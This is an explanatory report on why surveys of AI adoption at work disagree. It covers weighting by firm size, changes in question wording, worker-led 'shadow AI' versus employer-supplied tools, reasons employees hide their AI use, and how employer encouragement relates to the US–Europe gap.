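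| 69% | Firms using any of several kinds of AI, mostly weighted by employment, in four countries | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| 78% | The American part of the same survey | Nov 2025 | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Over 50% | Ramp customers that paid an AI company | Sept 2026 | St. Louis Fed |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | Allen |
| 50% | Employees who use AI at work | Feb 2026 | Tech Newsday |

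### Weighting firms by size

According to Allen, 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they account for only 27% of employment. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees account for 56%.

Imagine an economy of 100 firms. Ninety-five of them have 6 workers each, and 16% of these have adopted AI. The other five have 100 workers each, and 50% of these have adopted. The number of adopting firms is

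95 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.50 = 15.2 + 2.5 = 17.7,

so 17.7% of firms use AI. (The fractions of a firm do no harm if you think of the result as an average over many such groups.) The adopting firms employ

15.2 × 6 + 2.5 × 100 = 91.2 + 250 = 341.2

people, out of 1,070 in total, which is 31.9%. This is very close to the 18% and 32% in the Census data, and nothing about the firms' behaviour changed between the two calculations. Someone selling software to firms needs the 17.7%, while a labour ministry that wants to know how many people work somewhere with AI needs the 31.9%. Neither is the share of workers who use it. If half the staff of each adopting firm did so, and nobody elsewhere, that share would be 16%.

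The choice of firms to survey has a similar effect. Suppose a researcher studied the same kind of economy but contacted 40 small firms and 60 large ones. Even if each firm counted once, the result would be

0.40 × 16% + 0.60 × 50% = 36.4%,

about double the true share of firms. The American part of the executive survey has roughly this mix, because only 38% of the firms in it have fewer than 50 employees. Allen notes that its 78% is weighted by employment and that the share is 69.4% when each firm counts equally. But since large firms make up so much of the sample, 69.4% is not the share of American firms that use AI either.

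The combined figure of 69% for all four countries is close to that number by coincidence. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the American, British and German answers by employment, left the Australian ones unweighted, and then averaged the four countries, weighting each by its number of responses. They describe the result as a share of firms, but it is nearer to the share of workers whose firms use AI.

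Allen suggests that differences in the mix of firms account for a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. Weighting the Census figure by employment offers a rough check. It raises the figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points, so most of the other 46 must come from something else.

### What counts as using AI

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. According to Tabarrok, 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The bureau then replaced the phrase with "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. Grundy and Breaux explain that the old wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A furniture maker that used AI only for its website should have answered no in October and yes in December.

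Allen's breakdown by industry fits this reading. The new wording raised the rate by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. The old question already covered most of what a law firm might do with AI, because a law firm's product is documents, but it would have missed a factory's use of AI for paperwork.

Joining the two series into one line would show a boom at the end of 2025 that did not happen. The figures can just as easily suggest a slump. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census figures that appeared to show large companies retreating from AI, and Willison's version of it showed their rate falling from around 14% to 12% over the summer. Some of that may have been noise. Only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 responses in each survey round come from firms with at least 250 employees,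 so chance can easily move their rate by two points in a single round. Under the new wording, the rate for these firms then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

The wording changed again in October 2026, following an executive order. The bureau now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", notes that this was formerly called AI, and gives more concrete examples than before. Reported use was 24.6% in the last round under the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two rounds under the new one, so the change does not seem to have confused many people yet.

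Executives instead saw a list that included text generation with large language models, machine learning for data processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and ticked whatever their firm currently used. A list reminds people of things they would otherwise forget, and this one was broad enough to count a warehouse with robots but no chatbot. Text generation alone, which is closest to what most people now mean by AI, was used by 41% of firms across the four countries. In the United States the figure was 54%, weighted by employment. That is a fairer comparison with the Census figure of 32%, although the Census question also covers more than generative AI.

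### Who answers

The Census Bureau relies on whoever fills in the form, and about 10 to 11% of respondents say they do not know whether their business uses AI. This can explain only part of the gap, because even if all those firms used AI, the Bureau's figure would rise from 18% to at most 29%.

Allen considers two further explanations. Regular respondents to the Census survey may still interpret its question in the old, narrower way and leave out minor uses. Executives may feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI, because using it now looks like good management. Both explanations are plausible, and measuring how much each matters would require asking the same firms both surveys' questions.

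Firms also seem to be unaware of some of their staff's AI use. According to Bonney and colleagues, firms whose workers use AI for their own tasks account for 41% of employment, a figure that includes the workers at those firms who don't use AI. Yet in the worker survey, 41% of workers use generative AI. For both figures to be right, nearly everyone at those firms would have to use AI, and almost nobody elsewhere. Unlike the firm survey, the worker survey includes government employees and the self-employed, but that can hardly explain so large a discrepancy.

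Workers report more AI use than firms do, either because workers exaggerate or because firms don't know about all of it. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives themselves report such high rates. That is a fair point about executives, but it is weaker for the Census survey, where the person filling in the form may not know whether colleagues use AI on their phones.

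Worker surveys have their own weaknesses. The Real-Time Population Survey recruits from an online panel whose members earn at most a few dollars per survey, and they may be more at ease with new software than the average person. Its designers have checked for this. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out that the survey's results match government data on characteristics such as earnings and industry. Its figure for ChatGPT use is also close to that of a survey which sampled home addresses and included people without internet access.

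### Any use and regular use

Surveys of workers agree more closely on frequent use than on use in general. Allen reports that 41% of workers used AI at work at all in November 2025, 35% had used it in the previous week, and 12% used it daily. Gallup's figures for February 2026 were 50% for any use and 13% for daily use. Someone who tried ChatGPT twice last spring may answer yes or no to "Do you use generative AI for your job?", but someone who uses it every day would answer yes. The broad figure has continued to rise in the Real-Time Population Survey, and Poleg, who tracks its results, puts weekly use at nearly four in ten workers in the second quarter of 2026. The trend in Gallup's broad figure is less clear. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported in October that 54% of employees in a study by Gallup and two partner organisations had not used AI at work,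 so 46% had.

Hours give a better idea of how heavily workers use AI. Yotzov and colleagues also asked American employees how long they used generative AI, and the average, including people who did not use it, was 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If 41% of workers are users, as in the other survey, they average about 4.4 hours a week, or 11% of their working time. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys, but it shows how four in ten workers can use AI while it takes up less than a twentieth of all working time. A new British government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covers frequency of use and the percentage of staff who use AI, as well as whether a firm uses it at all.

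Bick and colleagues measured depth differently. In four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, they asked workers for their occupation, showed them the ten most important tasks listed for it in a US government database, and asked which of these they did and which they used generative AI for. They call generative AI use widespread but shallow. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but only one in six occupations exceeded 70%. No task reached 70% among the workers who do it, and for most tasks the majority did not use AI.

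Experience seems to explain some of the difference. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used generative AI for longer applied it to more tasks, and that workers whose jobs included a task well suited to it were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This seems to fit the learning explanation of diffusion, in which people have to make the effort of getting started only once. The pattern could also arise because enthusiasts start earlier and do more, so Bick and colleagues looked at influences on workplace use that should be unrelated to a person's enthusiasm. These also predicted use outside work. If learning explains the pattern, use should deepen for some years even without better tools.

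Exposure scores, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could affect, are often used in place of measurements of use. In the data of Bick and colleagues, they explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, possibly because of rules about private data. Planners should therefore be careful about using an exposure score to forecast which departments will use AI.

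The other substitute is to classify what people type into chatbots. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each done this, but the three classifications agree poorly with each other and with the worker survey, with every correlation below 0.4. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. A lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a clause is drafting a contract, but the chat looks like editing. Chat records are therefore good evidence of the kind of help people ask for but don't reliably show which occupations' work it supports.

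### Faster than the computer and the internet?

The claim that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies rests largely on work by Bick, Blandin and Deming. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* compares technologies from their first mass-market versions, dating the personal computer (PC) from the IBM PC of 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It found that overall use of generative AI had spread faster than either of the others, and that use at work had spread about as fast as the PC. An update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), found that after about three years roughly 55% of working-age adults used generative AI for some purpose, compared with about 30% for the internet and 20% for the PC at the same stage.

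AI's lead over the PC is smaller at work. About a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984, three years after the IBM PC was launched, and 41% used generative AI in November 2025. The 1984 figure includes terminals connected to mainframes, so it overstates how far the PC had spread.

Above all, the comparison leaves out cost. The basic IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, which is over $5,000 in today's money, and somebody had to buy one for each desk. ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that people already had. Much of the speed of generative AI's spread is therefore due to the two slower technologies it is being compared with already being in place.

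The starting dates are also debatable. Apple was already selling personal computers in 1977, and counting from then would make the PC seven years old in 1984 and its spread even slower. But OpenAI sold access to a language model in 2020, and counting from then would make generative AI five years old at the end of 2025 and reduce its lead over the PC.

The figures also treat heavy and light users alike. A payroll clerk who sat at a terminal all day in 1984 counts as one user, and so does someone who asked ChatGPT for a synonym last month. For a planner this is probably the most serious omission, because the clerk's way of working had already changed. Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared people rather than firms. The Census rounds suggest that about three quarters of American firms did not yet use AI in any function four years after ChatGPT came out.

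## Two ways in, through the employer and through the worker

Managers and workers can each bring AI into a firm without the other's involvement, which is one reason surveys of firms and surveys of workers disagree. The Census Bureau found both routes in a single survey. The software may be almost the same either way, but the costs and risks differ, as does what the firm learns about its own AI use.

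### How each route works

In a housing association whose staff answer letters from tenants, worker-led use might start when a caseworker hears from a friend that ChatGPT writes good letters, opens it in a browser and pastes in a complaint about a leaking roof. This takes a few minutes. In employer-led use, a director compares several products, asks a lawyer to read the contract, buys licences and sets up accounts, which can take months. The director also has to guess which jobs the tool will help with, while the caseworker already has a letter to answer.

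The caseworker pays nothing, or perhaps $20 a month for a better version, while the employer pays for the licences and usually some training and support.

The caseworker's tool has only the information the caseworker gives it. It cannot look up whether the tenant has reported the same leak before, whereas the employer can connect its own tool to the repairs database and decide who may see what. The caseworker may also enter too much, so that a tenant's name and medical details end up on another company's servers under terms the employer never agreed to. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI for its staff in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The paper also cites an IBM study in which one organisation in five had suffered a data breach because of shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without their employer's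 approval. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI. IBM sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings. Firms that lose track of AI may also be careless in other ways, so AI may not be responsible for all of the extra cost.

After a few weeks, the caseworker knows which complaints the tool handles well and which mistakes it makes, but the association learns this only if the caseworker tells someone. If staff use accounts that the association manages, it can see who uses the tool and how often, but it can't tell from that whether the letters have improved.

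When the caseworker leaves, they keep their personal account, along with the saved instructions and any tenants' details in old chats. If the employer manages the account, it can close it and pass the instructions on to the next person. But much of the skill is in the caseworker's head, and the association loses that either way.

In practice the two routes overlap. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of people working in critical infrastructure, found that some organisations knowingly tolerated unapproved use while staff waited for an official tool. One interviewee expected to block the unapproved tools only after supplying a "corporate-sanctioned version". Software suppliers had also switched on AI features in programs the organisations had already approved, so employees could use AI that nobody had approved or assessed for risk.

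### How common each route is

The best evidence on how common each route is comes from Germany. Between July and December 2024, Arntz and colleagues surveyed people who had worked in 2021 at establishments covered by an earlier survey of firms. They approached 98,049 people and completed 9,835 interviews, 9,410 of them usable. Three quarters of respondents answered online and the rest by telephone. Their employers were not involved, which probably made it easier to be frank. Highly skilled people made up 58% of respondents but only 16% of the workforce the survey was meant to represent. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. However, people who like new technology may also be more willing to spend half an hour answering questions about it, and the weights cannot correct for that.

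The survey covered more than generative AI. It defined AI as computer programs and machines that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, so a robot working alongside people on an assembly line would count. Even so, more than 80% of users had used text tools such as ChatGPT or the translation service DeepL.

Sixty-four percent of employees used AI at least occasionally, and about 20% used it often or always. Surveys of German firms had found AI in only 10 to 27% of them. Only about a third of users said their employer had introduced the AI tool that was most important to them at work. Of these users, 45% used AI regularly, compared with 23% of those whose main tool did not come from their employer.

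These figures fit together. The share of all employees who use AI regularly should be

0.644 × (1/3 × 0.45 + 2/3 × 0.23) ≈ 0.195,

which is the 20% the survey found. The two terms in the brackets are almost equal, so people with an employer's tool were a third of all users but half of the regular ones.

The other two thirds were not necessarily hiding their AI use, since the survey recorded who introduced a person's main tool but not whether the boss knew about it. Some of them may also have used other AI tools that their employer supplied.

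The gap between people with an employer's tool and those without one was largest for tools that individuals could hardly get themselves. A nurse can open a chatbot on a phone, for example, but only the hospital can buy a system that reads its scans. Among people with an employer's tool, 27% regularly used text tools, compared with 18% of those without one. Around half of those with an employer's tool used AI for diagnosis or analysis at all, compared with about 30% of those without.

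Arntz and colleagues then compared users with similar education and jobs in similar industries. Those with an employer's tool were about 8 percentage points more likely to have had training in the past year. They rated the gains in speed, quality and quantity of work 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, where the average was about 2. They were also 3 to 7 percentage points more likely to say that AI assigned their tasks, set their working hours or evaluated their performance, though only 1% to 3% of all employees reported each of these. The link with employer-led use is not surprising, since workers would rarely choose to install such software for themselves.

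The German survey found little sign that employers who hand out a tool reach people who would never have started by themselves. Whether the employer or the worker introduced the tool, growth in use since 2019 was concentrated among people with more education and more complex jobs. Employees with a degree or a master craftsperson's qualification were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to have increased their use than those without any qualification, and women were about 6 percentage points less likely than men. Who introduced the tool made a clear difference mainly in the public sector, where employees were less likely to have increased their use through a tool from their employer.

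### What a single survey cannot show

The researchers interviewed each person once, so they could not tell what came first. An employer's tool may lead people to use AI more, or employers may give tools first to people who already use AI a lot. The difference matters to anyone who is about to buy licences. If the tool explained the whole gap, giving one to every current user would raise regular use from 20% to

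0.644 × 0.45 ≈ 0.29,

or 29% of employees. If employers had simply picked out the keenest users, regular use would stay at 20%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and Arntz and colleagues do not claim that the tool causes the difference.

When they compared only colleagues in the same workplace, the differences in training and supervision disappeared. Employers that introduce AI seem to train all their staff more, including those who prefer their own tools, so a worker who switched to the employer's tool would not necessarily get more training. The differences in how often people used AI and how much they felt they gained remained. This strengthens the case that the tool itself matters, although the keenest people in an office may still get licences first. The gains are also people's own estimates, and nobody measured their output.

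The survey also cannot show whether light, worker-led use is a stage that people pass through. That requires following the same people over time, as *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) does with a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Most of the growth after 2024 came from occasional users becoming frequent ones, not from people new to AI. Many of the Germans who used AI occasionally in 2024 may therefore have since used it more, with or without their employer's help.

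### Why workers keep quiet

*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world, in which 61% of employees who used AI avoided revealing it and 44% had used it in ways that broke their employer's rules. Free public tools were used by 70% and tools from the employer by 42%, so at least 12% used both. Buying a tool therefore does not stop all staff from using their own.

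People may not admit their AI use even to researchers. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. The students reported much less use for themselves than for others. Some may have overestimated their peers' use, but the gap suggests that survey respondents are embarrassed about using AI. If German employees felt the same way, worker-led use was more common than the survey found.

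One reason to keep quiet about using AI is the fear of looking less able. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how much this fear affects people's work. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs, to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. After choosing a category, they saw the answer of an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. Everyone earned $10. A human resources specialist scored the workers, and those with better scores had a better chance of being invited back for twice the pay.

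Almog divided the workers at random into three groups of about 150. For one group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. For the other two, the specialist also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each worker would be if they repeated the task with the same AI.

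Workers whose AI use was private switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for workers whose use was visible. Final accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group. Both groups got around 55% of their first guesses right, so the AI added about 24 percentage points when its use was private and about 20 when it was visible. Workers whose use was visible gave up roughly a seventh of the benefit, even though they were competing for a job in which only accuracy was supposed to count.

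Almog explains this with a simple model. Suppose a worker believes their own answer is right with probability p, and the AI is right with probability κ. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever p is below κ, which here is 0.85. If the worker expects to lose points for relying on AI, they switch only when

p < κ − λ,

where λ is the expected penalty, measured in accuracy. Between κ − λ and κ, the worker knows that the AI is probably the better judge and ignores it anyway.

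To estimate the size of the penalty, Almog brought back 93 of the workers to score 20 others, with a bonus for picking accurate ones. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. A worker who expected to be judged this way should set λ at 0.36 and switch to the AI's answer only when less than 49% sure of their own. Someone who was 60% sure would keep their answer, although the AI had an 85% chance of being right. The scorers may have reasoned that a worker who often switches knows less, but this should hardly have mattered if final accuracy was the same, because the next job came with the same AI.

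The fear was also hard to remove. Almog told one of the two groups whose AI use was visible that the specialist already knew they all had a strong record on Upwork, but this group relied on AI no more than the other. Another part of the experiment suggests workers worried that using AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. At the end of the job, they could choose one good quality for the public feedback on their profile. When the feedback would also reveal whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement rose from 12% to 26%.

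The participants were freelancers on a half-hour job, and an employee with ten years in a firm may worry less about one manager's impression. The AI labelled pictures rather than writing text. The experiment also measured how much people cut their AI use when they cannot hide it, not how much use they hide when they can. Still, someone who would rather lose accuracy than be seen relying on AI will presumably hide their use when possible.

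Unclear rules are another reason. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed and surveyed freelancers, surveyed clients, and then showed the clients' AI policies to a new group of 100 freelancers, who regularly misread what the policies allowed. A client might permit AI for "minor" tasks, but freelancers thought drafting an email was always minor, while clients thought it depended on who would receive it. The most common practice was to mention AI only if the client asked. Almost two thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could usually tell when AI had been used, so they took silence as consent, but clients were far less sure of this. Employees can ask a manager, which should help, but only if the manager knows the answer.

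A ban is clearer, but it may not stop people from using AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, included eight people whose companies had prohibited generative AI, five of whom admitted to using it in secret. Another participant, whose company allowed only certain approved models, described their use vaguely, fearing that details would lead to new restrictions. These numbers are small, and the participants had more to lose than most workers if they gave the tools up.

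The evidence that people hide AI out of fear for their jobs is less direct. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, used an AI to interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. In the general sample of 1,000, 55% expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, and 69% mentioned the stigma of using it at work. Neither figure shows that the anxious people were the ones who hid their use. Anthropic recruited the participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks, so they are not typical of all workers.

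Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed the same interviews in *The Fabricated Front* and found cases in which workers clearly benefited from staying silent. One software developer's team shared AI tools openly with each other but hid them completely from management. The developer finished a task in 16 minutes, did not tell the employer how little time it had taken, and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend. An honest report would probably have brought another task. The employer's records presumably showed a normal day's work, so no productivity survey would have found the gain.

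Another interviewee, who owned a small handyman business, had realised that the firm's graphic designer was "just using AI". The owner did not confront the designer, but began writing instructions as if for the AI and wondered whether to "skip the middleman". The designer may not have known that their job was at risk.

### What the firm does not learn

A worker's discovery changes how a firm works only if the worker tells colleagues, the colleagues try it, and someone with authority changes the procedure. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, studied the early part of this process. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, accounting and software, for just under an hour each. All used generative AI at work at least once a week, and none worked for an organisation that banned it.

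The interviewees relied on colleagues to find out what the tools could do. A software engineer learned at a weekly meeting that Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, could write tests for his code, which he had not thought of. Yet the interviewees also carefully removed traces of AI from their own work. A cybersecurity engineer who used AI every day would not admit it while the company's rules were still in draft, and suspected that everyone else was silent for the same reason. A social media manager fixed a colleague's spreadsheet formula with AI and let her think he was a genius, because he liked being the person others came to for help.

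He gained a reputation, but she did not learn that she could have fixed the formula herself, and their employer did not find out about a good use for AI among its own staff.

Van Nuenen and colleagues found more openness between colleagues, and a sharper divide between them and their managers. Both studies may be right, because programmers who use the same tools have little to hide from each other, while the only AI user in an office has more. In either case, what workers know does not reach the people who buy licences and plan training. The mapping problem is therefore partly one of communication, since some staff have already solved parts of it.

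AI can also stop questions from reaching senior staff. One medical student in the interviews asked a medical AI tool questions they were too nervous to ask a senior doctor. This may have been a good way to learn, but the senior doctor lost a chance to notice what the student didn't know.

Workers also keep quiet about using AI for reasons other than fear. A data analyst in Xia and colleagues' study would have been glad to explain her methods, but her coworkers only wanted the answer. Others thought AI was no more worth mentioning than Google or Excel. Removing traces of AI can also improve the work, because rewriting a bland paragraph until it no longer sounds like a chatbot usually makes it better. A rule requiring everyone to declare every use would therefore produce many uninteresting reports and, on Almog's evidence, might also make people use AI less.

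### Is the worker's route new?

Arntz and colleagues write that the spread of AI "differs fundamentally from earlier technological waves". They argue that earlier general purpose technologies needed firms to invest in hardware, infrastructure and training, whereas workers can now access AI through free or cheap websites. If they are right, research and policy that treat the firm as the adopter will miss much of AI's spread.

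Workers can bring AI into an organisation themselves, which they could not do with factory electricity or diesel locomotives. The contrast with office technology is much weaker, because departments and individual staff were already buying personal computers and spreadsheets in the 1980s, sometimes to get around the computing department. Webmail, file-sharing services and smartphones later came into offices in a similar way. IT departments have long called this shadow IT, and *Detecting Shadow AI* describes generative AI as the "most rapid wave" of it so far.

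It is hard to say whether workers introduce a larger share of AI tools now than they did of spreadsheets in the 1980s. There seems to be no representative survey from that decade that asked people whether they or their employer had introduced the spreadsheet they used, so the German figure of one third can't be compared with an earlier one. Some of the consequences also appeared with spreadsheets. Xia and colleagues point to research in which staff kept what they knew to themselves, and organisations were left with files that others struggled to use.

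Three differences hold up, and one is price. An early personal computer was so expensive that somebody with a budget usually had to approve it. Even machines that came in "from below" were usually bought through a department, which left an invoice. A single employee can start using a chatbot without anyone's approval or any trace in the firm's accounts. This applies mainly to light use. Heavy use can cost far more than most people would pay themselves for their employer's benefit, so workers may be less likely to bring in AI on their own as their use grows.

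Installation is another difference. A personal computer sat on a desk where everyone could see it, and IT departments could later stop staff from installing programs on it. A chatbot runs in a browser, and if the firm blocks the website, employees can use it on their phones, as one interviewee in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* mentioned. Webmail had the same advantage, so this difference separates AI from the spreadsheet but not from every later technology.

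The most important difference between chatbots and spreadsheets is probably that people can use the same chatbot for almost any desk job. Spreadsheets went first to people who worked with figures, so a manager in 1985 could guess which departments had them. Colleagues could also recognise a spreadsheet file, open it and read the formulas. A letter drafted with AI looks like any other letter, and its writer might be a lawyer, a teacher or a caseworker. An employer who wants to know where AI is in use has to ask the staff, who have reasons not to answer.

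## What employers do that raises or distorts use

Employers can encourage AI use, supply tools, run training courses, count AI use in performance reviews, or make it compulsory. These measures differ in cost and in how easily staff can comply without doing anything useful.

### Encouragement, tools and training

The best comparison of the first three measures comes from *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which uses an international version of the Real-Time Population Survey. The survey covered workers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 responses per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. Respondents came from a commercial online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match official statistics on each country's workforce. In the 2026 round, 43% of American workers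 used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

Workers in the 2026 round also said whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, trained them in it, and supplied at least one tool, either licensed or made for the firm. Among workers who received none of these, 10% used AI, compared with 21% of those who received only a tool and 47% of those who received only encouragement. Training made no difference once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools.

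The workers counted in the 47% had no tool from their employer, so they must have used free services or paid for their own. Employers can apparently get a good deal of AI use just by approving of it, but they then face all the drawbacks of worker-led use, such as customers' details ending up in personal accounts.

It is less clear what the workers meant by encouragement. Bick and colleagues suggest that it may make people aware of the tools, show them practical uses or give them room to experiment. It could also simply mean a manager telling the housing association's caseworkers that they may draft letters with ChatGPT, which would remove one reason to hide their use. Part of the 37-point difference may therefore arise because encouraged workers are more willing to report their use in a survey.

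Staff often make little use of a tool their employer supplies. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customer service staff received an assistant that suggested replies. They could choose in each chat whether to use the suggestions, and did so in 21.5% of chats. Newer staff and those with lower customer ratings used the assistant more. They probably had the most to gain, so average use may be low partly because experienced staff judged, rightly or wrongly, that they could do without it.

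*Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) reviews similar evidence from other firms. In a study of 500 firms, only about half of the 100,000 engineers had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their employer bought them. When Microsoft introduced its Copilot assistant to some of its own staff, use spiked and then fell sharply because employees had no protected time to learn it. Use recovered only after Microsoft deliberately changed how it managed the rollout.

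The result for training is surprising, but it has several possible explanations. The survey question counts a half-hour video the same as a month of coaching. Training may also affect how well people use AI more than whether they use it, which is what the survey measured. Firms that train their staff usually also encourage them to use AI and supply the tools, so the effects are hard to separate.

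The content of training also matters. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer. Training that changed how staff thought about AI helped them, while a prescribed procedure for working with it lowered the quality and quantity of their output. Attendance matters too, and in research Imas describes at a car manufacturer, a restaurant chain and a retailer, it depended heavily on the middle manager. When a manager whose teams usually trained a lot took over a team that had trained little, participation rose within weeks. That training was not about AI, but there is no obvious reason AI courses would differ.

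### The gap between the United States and Europe

Bick and colleagues used their survey to ask why Americans use AI more at work than Europeans. Part of the answer could be that the United States has more of the kinds of workers and firms that use AI heavily everywhere. To measure this, they used a standard technique called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It starts with American data and estimates how much more likely a worker is to use AI if they have a degree, for example, or work at a large firm. It then calculates what American use would be if the country had, say, Germany's mix of workers and firms. In symbols,

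A_c − A_US = (X_c − X_US) β_US + remainder,

where A is the share of workers who use AI, c is the European country, X is the list of shares of workers with each characteristic, and β_US is the list of differences in AI use that go with those characteristics in the United States.

The average gap was 10.9 percentage points. Differences in the mix of workers and firms accounted for 6.1 points, or 55%, and about two thirds of that came from occupation, industry and firm size. These differences accounted for the whole gap in Sweden and none of it in Britain. In Germany, France and Italy, a large part of the gap remained unexplained.

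The researchers then added encouragement from the employer to the list of characteristics. Suppose, to take an invented case, that employers encourage 50% of American workers and 27% of European ones, and that encouragement goes with a 37-point difference in use, as it did among workers without tools or training. Encouragement would then account for

(0.27 − 0.50) × 0.37 ≈ −0.085,

or 8.5 points of the gap. The real calculation gave a similar answer. Encouragement alone accounted for 80% of the average gap, which is about 8.7 points. Together with the mix of workers and firms, it accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six countries and 67% in Britain.

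The 55% and the 80% add up to more than 100% because they overlap. The jobs and firms that are more common in the United States also tend to come with more encouragement, so part of the gap counted under occupation or firm size in the first calculation is counted under encouragement in the second. *Mind the Gap* gives the 80% as a share of the whole gap. A slide in Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, instead describes it as a share of the gap that remains after allowing for the mix of workers and firms, which would make it only 36% of the total.

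Encouragement also helps predict which workers within a country use AI. Age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size together explained 16% to 19% of the variation in who used AI, depending on the country. Adding encouragement raised this to 42% to 47%.

Good management seems to raise AI use mainly through encouragement, tools and training. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewarded performance, promoted on merit and dealt with persistent poor performance. Workers at employers that did more of this used AI more, which fits the earlier findings on management and computers. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for those three factors. So these firms do not seem to rely on bonuses to make staff seek out AI by themselves.

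### Does encouragement cause use?

Firms may encourage AI where it is already useful, in which case the encouragement would explain nothing. To see how far this could go, imagine 200 jobs, of which 100 suit AI and 100 do not. Half the workers in the suitable jobs use it, and 6% of the others, whatever their employer tells them. The employer encourages AI in 90 of the suitable jobs and 10 of the others. The share of encouraged workers who use it is then

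(90 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.06) / 100 ≈ 46%,

while for the rest it is

(10 × 0.50 + 90 × 0.06) / 100 ≈ 10%.

This is almost exactly the difference in the survey, and yet encouragement had no effect at all.

The example requires employers to be very good at identifying jobs that suit AI, and the mapping problem suggests that most are not. Bick and colleagues also controlled for occupation and industry, which should remove the crudest differences in suitability. But use may also lead to encouragement. A manager who sees three people on the team getting good results from Claude may well start recommending it to the others. Bick and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational.

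Demirer (2026) points out in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”* that Americans also use generative AI more outside work, at 61% compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Encouragement at work does not easily explain this gap. Some Americans may have picked up the habit at work, but employers hardly decide whether people use AI in their own time. In the European countries, around 15% to 23% of people had never heard of generative AI, compared with 12% of Americans. Demirer also mentions regulation, since companies have delayed most of their AI features in Europe. Attitudes are a less likely explanation, because surveys find similarly low trust in AI in Europe and the US.

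Sadun asks whether European firms have good reasons for encouraging AI less. Where labour law makes it hard to reassign staff, a firm may gain less from AI and so have less reason to promote it. A campaign to make managers more enthusiastic would then achieve little. The survey results would look the same if managers simply didn't know what AI can do, or feared resistance from senior experts, but in that case the campaign could achieve a lot.

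Sadun calls for surveys that follow the same firms over time and record their age, ownership and working practices, which would help. But the cleanest test would be for a firm to vary encouragement at random. A bank with 200 branches could ask 100 managers, chosen by lot, to recommend AI to their staff, and wait six months before asking the other 100. The two groups of branches would have equally suitable jobs on average, so a difference in use would be due to the encouragement. A difference well below 37 points would suggest that the survey result mostly reflected firms encouraging AI where it already worked.

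### Managers and colleagues

Staff seem to take their cue on AI from the people closest to them at work. In the Gallup panel that Makridis analysed, employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after allowing for age, education and other differences. The share who strongly agreed that their employer had communicated such a strategy has risen from 15% in 2024 to 26%. The best predictor of whether employees saw a clear strategy was how much useful feedback they got at work. Makridis takes this to mean that people infer the strategy from their managers' daily behaviour, not from a policy document.

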